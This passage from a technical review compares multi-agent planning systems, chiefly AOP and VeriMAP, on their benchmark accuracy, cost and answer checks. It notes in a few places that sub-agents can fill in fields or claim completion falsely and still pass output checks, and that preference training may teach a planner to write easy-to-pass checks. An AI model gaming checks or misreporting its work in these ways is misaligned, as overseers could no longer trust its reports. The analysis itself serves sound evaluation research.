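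| AOP without representative works | 41.1% | 5,100 | 38 |

Ordinary delegation did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone and used about seven times as many tokens. AOP beat the best competing method by about 12 questions, which could be due to chance. But it also led by five percentage points on each of two other question sets, so the advantage is probably real.

The detector contributed the most, although it does not use predicted ability. Without it, AOP fell below both ReAct and HUSKY. In an extended version, the detector also checked before each call whether the sub-agent had all the earlier results it needed, which raised accuracy to 46.2%. A later planner, *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), also checks that each set of sub-tasks covers the task it came from.

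Predicted ability was still useful. AOP without the detector scored about as well as asking every sub-agent, using roughly a third of the tokens. Better data also improved the predictions, and replacing a model's grades with human grades raised AOP's accuracy to 46.9%. A reward model trained on Husky-QA lost only 2 to 2.5 points on each of the other two question sets, compared with a model trained on that set. *Agora* (2026), which assigns each sub-task by auction to the highest-scoring agent, measured planning and assignment separately. On AIME competition problems with a weak planner, splitting the task raised accuracy from 71.69% to 83.30%, and the auction raised it further to 90.00%.

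The value of the representative works is less clear. Removing them lowered AOP's score by 2.6 points in the table above. In another test on the same questions, AOP scored 31.8% with descriptions only and 43.7% with descriptions and works, a difference of 11.9 points. Both tests seem to remove the same information, and the paper doesn't explain why the results differ so much.

### An average can't flag one bad answer

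A network that minimises squared error learns the average score for each kind of sub-task. Like a planner trained on reward, it can't identify which answers will be wrong. If a sub-agent gives perfect answers for 80% of shops and useless ones for the rest, its expected score is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so AOP would send it the sub-tasks for every shop.

The average can also favour the riskier sub-agent. A sub-agent that answers perfectly five times in eight and uselessly otherwise averages 5, which is high enough to go ahead. Another that always gives a relevant, complete answer with a small error scores 4, which is too low. A planner that could correct small errors might well prefer the second sub-agent.

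AOP does not test the answer after the call. A language-model judge gave AOP's plans average scores of 0.938 for solvability and 0.969 for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet more than half of the final answers were wrong. Some may have been marked wrong only because prices and populations change. For the rest, either the judge was too generous or many errors arose in work that had looked solvable. Li and colleagues don't say how a running system determines that it has solved a question, so the record of past work may preserve some of those errors.

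### How VeriMAP tests an answer

VeriMAP's planner writes tests along with the plan. Each sub-task has an instruction, named inputs and outputs, and one or more tests. A test can be a short Python program or a written criterion that a language model applies. The sub-agent never sees the original task.

The system runs every check on each answer. If any check fails, the sub-agent tries again with the error message or the judge's explanation. After three failed attempts, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan, and work restarts from the beginning. The system gives up after five plans. A faulty check can therefore waste a lot of computation, because one sub-task could run up to 15 times, and the sub-tasks before it would run again under each new plan.

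Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a competition problem. It asks for a number *x* that is never a solution of the following equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = −(*x*⁴ + *x*³ − 2*x*²) / (*x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4)

The sub-agent returned both *x* = 2 and *x* = −2 because the denominator is zero at each. Only 2 is correct, because the original equation becomes 16 = 0 there, which is false for every *a*. At *x* = −2 the numerator is also zero, and the equation becomes 0 = 0, which holds for every *a*.

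A general-purpose verifier accepted both numbers because both make the denominator zero, the same argument the sub-agent had given. The planner's check instead substituted each number into the original equation. It rejected any number that left an expression containing *a* or reduced the equation to 0 = 0. The check rejected −2, and the sub-agent corrected its answer on the next attempt.

This check tests for wrong numbers in the list but not for missing ones, so an empty list would pass. The planner would need a second check for missing numbers.

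### VeriMAP's accuracy and cost

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 was the planner and the smaller GPT-4o mini did the sub-tasks. The five test sets cover questions about news articles (MultiHopRAG), programming (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (Olympiads).

| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
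| GPT-4o mini alone | 61.2% | 81.1% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Delegation, no checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Delegation, general verifier | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP without replanning | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |
| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

On GSM8K, splitting the work lowered scores substantially, and much of the benefit of checking came from recovering that loss. The version without checks borrows AOP's general set-up, but its planner works with tools instead of specialist sub-agents, so its scores aren't a test of AOP.

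VeriMAP's lead over GPT-4.1 alone is large only on MultiHopRAG. On BigCodeBench-Hard it is three tasks out of 74, and on Olympiads it is two problems out of 500. The 9.8-point gain on Olympiads in the paper's introduction came from using o3, a stronger reasoning model, as the planner. On MultiHopRAG, VeriMAP scored 10.0 points below the general verifier with o3 as planner and 14.4 points below it with Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison with the general verifier also doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because only VeriMAP requires named, structured inputs and outputs.

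VeriMAP's additional cost over a single agent was modest, on the order of $0.001 per task. According to Xu and colleagues, the sub-agents accounted for most of the cost, followed by the checks and then the planner. Code checks are cheap because they need no further model calls. The system ran an average of 14.15 code checks and 2.41 natural-language checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard, compared with 0.25 code checks and 7.36 natural-language checks on MultiHopRAG.

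VeriMAP also tried training the planner on 300 pairs of better and worse plans. Accuracy rose to 44.85% on Olympiads but fell to 64.77% on MultiHopRAG. A plan was labeled better if its run ended in a verified success and worse if its checks failed. Since the planner writes the checks as part of the plan, these labels could teach it to write checks that are easy to pass.

### What a passed check tells the planner

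The published error rates can be used to calculate how far a planner could trust an answer that passed verification. The rates appear to be shares of all tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, wrong answers that passed the general verifier made up 71.62% of tasks, and correct answers made up 28.38%. These add up to 100%, so that verifier must have passed every answer. The table gives the same calculation for VeriMAP. It omits HumanEval, whose figures seem to come from varying numbers of tasks.

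| Test set | Correct | Wrong but passed | Correct but failed | Correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 78.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% | 78% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 40.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% | 45% |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 94% |
| Olympiads | 41.2% | 55.4% | 1.0% | 42% |

On Olympiads, answers that passed the checks were hardly more likely to be correct than answers overall (42% compared with 41%). The checks had still helped earlier by catching errors that the sub-agents then fixed. The system keeps trying until an answer passes, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that the checks can't detect. A planner should therefore use failed checks to prompt more work, but shouldn't treat a final pass as strong evidence that the answer is right.

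The checks also rejected 16 of the 30 correct answers on BigCodeBench-Hard. Such errors are more likely when an answer must pass every check. If each of 14 checks wrongly rejected a correct answer 2% of the time, independently of the others, about a quarter of correct answers would fail.

### Checks that look beyond the answer

Ao and colleagues' theorem implies that rereading only the sub-agent's answer adds no evidence. For example, if the planner requires a field called "phoned", a sub-agent that never phoned can still write "true" there and pass the check. Searching the execution log for a completed call would catch this.

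VeriMAP's code checks have this limitation because they can use only the sub-task's inputs and outputs. From these, a program can recompute the result of the equation, but it can't establish whether a phone call took place. The written checks are less limited, since the judging model has the same tools as the sub-agent and must use them to verify every claim. Even so, nearly all the wrong answers on MultiHopRAG passed. The judge and the sub-agent were both GPT-4o mini, so the judge may have repeated the sub-agent's mistakes.

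*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running a test or querying a service as verification, but not writing that something "looks correct". The instructions in *Veritas* (2026) similarly require a check to confirm that the key actions happened, even when the final result looks reasonable. In an example from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent was asked for one video but recorded three clips. Two other judges accepted its claim to have finished, but a verifier that read the device's media store found the extra clips.

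*DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which predates AOP and VeriMAP, applied the idea to robots. A language model chooses the next skill, such as carrying a box to a table, and writes a constraint, such as "robot holds box". While the fixed skill runs, a vision model checks the constraint every 0.2 seconds. If the box falls, the robot stops and the planner chooses again. In the hardest simulated version of this task, the robot succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 46% for a system that checked only after each skill. With a fine-tuned vision model, DoReMi matched the 96% success rate of a system with perfect feedback after each skill, and took 37 seconds instead of 61. Success depended heavily on the vision model's accuracy. In a food-collecting task, with the same planner and skills, fine-tuning the vision model cut its errors from 35 to 7 in 138 judgements and raised success in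 the hardest version from 37% to 91%.

### When the planner writes the wrong check

A planner that misunderstands the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its checks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 current models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and asked for checking programs that would accept every valid solution and reject the rest. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions.

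In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected everything. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions. Testing the program beforehand didn't expose the mistake because the model's own test solution also left out the query.

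Exploring the environment before finishing a check can make the check more accurate. In a task about exchanging a purchase, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange before finishing its check, which then accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones. In another run, the same model relied on an exchange it had never successfully carried out, and its check accepted none of the valid solutions. VeriMAP's planner is closer to the second case because it writes its first checks before any sub-agent has acted.

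Writing checks early can still help catch more faults. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked models to write tests for faulty programs that the same models had produced. Tests written before the code detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after it detected 14%, apparently because the models copied their own mistakes into the tests. The best time to write a check may therefore be after the planner has looked at the environment but before it has seen the sub-agent's answer. When VeriMAP replans, its checks become less independent of the sub-agents' answers, because the planner sees the failed answers while it writes new checks.

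Even a correct check covers only one sub-task at one moment. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that VeriMAP's checks test outputs and wouldn't detect an agent using another's outdated information. For example, a sub-agent could correctly report that a shop is open and pass every check, but the shop could close before the planner updates the map.
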